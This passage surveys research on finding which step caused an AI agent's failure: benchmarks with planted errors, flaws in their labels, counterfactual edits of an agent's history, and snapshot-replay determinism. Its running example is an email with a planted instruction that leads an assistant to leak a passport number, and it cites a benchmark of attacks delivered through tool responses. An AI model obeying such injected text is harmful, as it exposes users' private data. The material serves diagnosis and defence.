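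That figure is now out of date. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on the same task, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. The models found the right step in 43% to 52% of short logs, which average 9 steps, and 25% to 39% of long ones, which average 29. The percentages for long logs are consistent with a set of only 28, in which case one log changes the result by 3.6 points.

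*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds counterfactual reasoning by having an LLM predict how correcting a step would change the outcome. This improved step accuracy on Who&When by up to 8.27%. *AgenTracer* uses actual replays and planted errors to label training data for a small model, which then needs only the log.

*TRACE* (August 2026) looks for faults in what an agent reads, such as an outdated document or a wrong tool description. Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026) give an LLM the agent's recorded steps in reverse order, along with the difference between what the user expected and what the agent delivered. The LLM picks the earliest step that introduced the error. On synthetic logs, it picked the right step 72.7% of the time and ranked it in the top three 85% of the time. The paper reports 60 logs, but no whole number out of 60 gives 72.7%, so that figure probably comes from fewer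 logs.

A second LLM then opens the suspect files and proposes a fix. It chose both the right file and the right type of edit in 82% of cases. Zhao and colleagues call this rate "fix effectiveness", but they compared the proposals with labels and did not re-run the agent with the fix in place. The method also relies on the agent's written reasoning to show which sources it used. In the inbox example, if the assistant claimed to be answering a genuine request from an airline, an LLM reading the log might believe the claim.

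### Planted errors and the clues they leave

*Who&When Pro* (2026) uses planted errors instead of human labels. Its software replays the first part of a successful run exactly, introduces an error at one step, and lets the agent continue. This produced 12,326 failed runs, each with a known faulty step, from 26 benchmarks.

Xu and Gao (2026) tested models on 311 of these runs in *Auditing Failure Attribution*. The runs came from ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 58.8% of them, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. But a simple word-based classifier that looked at each step separately found it in all 311. On 3,276 runs from another agent, such a classifier was right 95.2% of the time using only the agent's reasoning.

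The ALFAgent runs contain an even simpler clue, because the agent's written reasoning stops after the planted error. Choosing the last step with any reasoning is therefore right 99.7% of the time. Small models trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, far above GPT-4.1. When Xu and Gao added task-related reasoning to the steps after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points, while those of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell by at most 9.

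Natural failures may not contain clues like these. On another benchmark, AFTraj, a word-based classifier found 65.7% of planted errors but 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of planted errors and 54.5% of natural ones. Planting an error establishes the cause of a failure, but a method can still find the planted error without tracing causes.

Many failures may have no single step that caused them. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied 596 failed customer-service runs on τ-bench. They replayed each agent's changes to the database and looked for the earliest one after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 runs (11.1%) contained such a step. In most of the others, the agent gave up while success was still possible, and the convention is to label the point where it gave up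 as the failure step. Always choosing the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time, but it did little better than chance on the failures that replay had confirmed. The step that leaks a passport number is easier to locate, because a particular call does the damage.

### A standard for claims about an agent's history

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (November 2026), Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that reading transcripts isn't enough to establish a cause. They propose that anyone who attributes an agent's action to something in its history should support the claim with an experiment that restores the agent mid-run, changes only that part of the history, and lets the same agent continue. They also accept a method that needs fewer resources if earlier experiments of this kind have validated it.

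They describe four ways to edit the history, which the inbox example can illustrate:

- **Healed history** repairs whatever went wrong, for example by removing the planted line from the stranger's email. If the leaks stop, the line was necessary.
- **A provenance swap** keeps the words and changes their apparent source, for example by moving the planted line into the user's message.
- **A placebo history** puts harmless text of the same length in place of the original, which separates the effect of the words from the effect of a shorter context.
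- **Counterfactual injection** adds an error where there was none. If the planted line produces leaks in a clean run, it was sufficient in that context.

The environment stays the same in all four cases, so the experiment measures only the effect of what the agent sees. The edited history can therefore contradict the environment. For example, if the assistant has already sent an email and the researcher deletes the record of it from the history, the email is still in the outbox. Measuring the total effect would require starting from a step before the assistant sent the email.

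Pakhomov and Nijkamp also show how counting cases can mislead. In ActBench, a collection of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the unsafe actions followed attacks delivered through responses from online services rather than local files, memory or tool descriptions. But 84.6% of the tasks they could classify delivered the attack that way, so a similar share of unsafe actions would be expected even if the route made no difference. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, they found an odds ratio of 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show that either route was more dangerous.

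### Identical snapshots that ran differently

The proposed standard also requires a replay certificate, which measures how closely an unedited restored run matches the original. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, none of the earlier re-running methods they examined reports one. Causal Agent Replay is designed to report how often a replay repeats the recorded actions, but Shah's paper gives no figure.

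They tested their own snapshot software on 24 states from AgentCE-Bench, where tools can fail at random. A fixed script chose the actions, so no LLM added randomness. They saved each state, restored it in a new process with the same random seed, and compared the continuation with the live run. The continuation differed for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time.

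The saved files were identical byte for byte, but they left out the position in the random number stream. A seed produces a fixed sequence of numbers, and the live run had already used some of them by the time of the snapshot. The restored copy restarted the sequence from the beginning, so different tool calls failed. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also restored the position, all 24 states matched the live run at both failure rates.

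Comparing restored copies with each other or checking the final grade would have missed the problem. Five copies restored from the same snapshot agreed in all 24 states because they all started from the same wrong position. The final grade stayed the same because the script retried failed tools until they worked. An LLM agent might instead change its plan after a tool fails, but this test doesn't show how often that would happen.

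### Checking attribution scores with re-runs

To check whether the stranger's email deserves its high score, an investigator should first re-run the agent several times from the restored state without any edits. The recorded leak is one possible outcome, and these re-runs show how often it normally happens. The investigator should then remove the email, re-run the agent, and compare the leak rates. Removing a low-scoring email of similar length instead would show whether the higher-scoring email has a larger effect.

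The re-run has to start from a step that matches what the score measures. If the assistant's reasoning repeats the stranger's instruction, removing the email and re-running only the call should confirm the email's small direct effect, while re-running from before the reasoning would show its much larger total effect. The larger effect wouldn't mean that a small score for the direct effect was wrong.

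A few re-runs can confirm a large effect but can't check a whole ranking. If removing an email cuts the leak rate from 95% to 5%, ten runs with the email and ten without will usually make the difference obvious. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 90%, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 430 runs of each. Neither Shah nor Bonagiri and colleagues compared their results with LIME, SHAP or leave-one-out scores for the context, so it is unclear how often re-runs would confirm even the large effects those scores identify.

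Hosted models add another difficulty, because the investigator doesn't control the hardware or software that runs them. Shah notes that even at temperature 0, where the model should always choose its most probable token, rounding differences can change the output depending on which other requests the provider processes at the same time. Some current models don't accept a temperature setting. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests to a hosted model at temperature 1 with the same seed, none of four comparable calls came back the same, while all 34 calls did on a system they ran themselves. The hosted sample is tiny, and they couldn't rule out that the provider had ignored the seed.

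With a hosted model, an investigator can usually estimate how often the assistant leaks with and without the stranger's email, but can't establish whether the recorded run would have leaked without it. A local model with a fixed seed can repeat a run exactly if it handles one request at a time. But if the agent used a closed model, re-running it on a local one only shows what a different model would have done.
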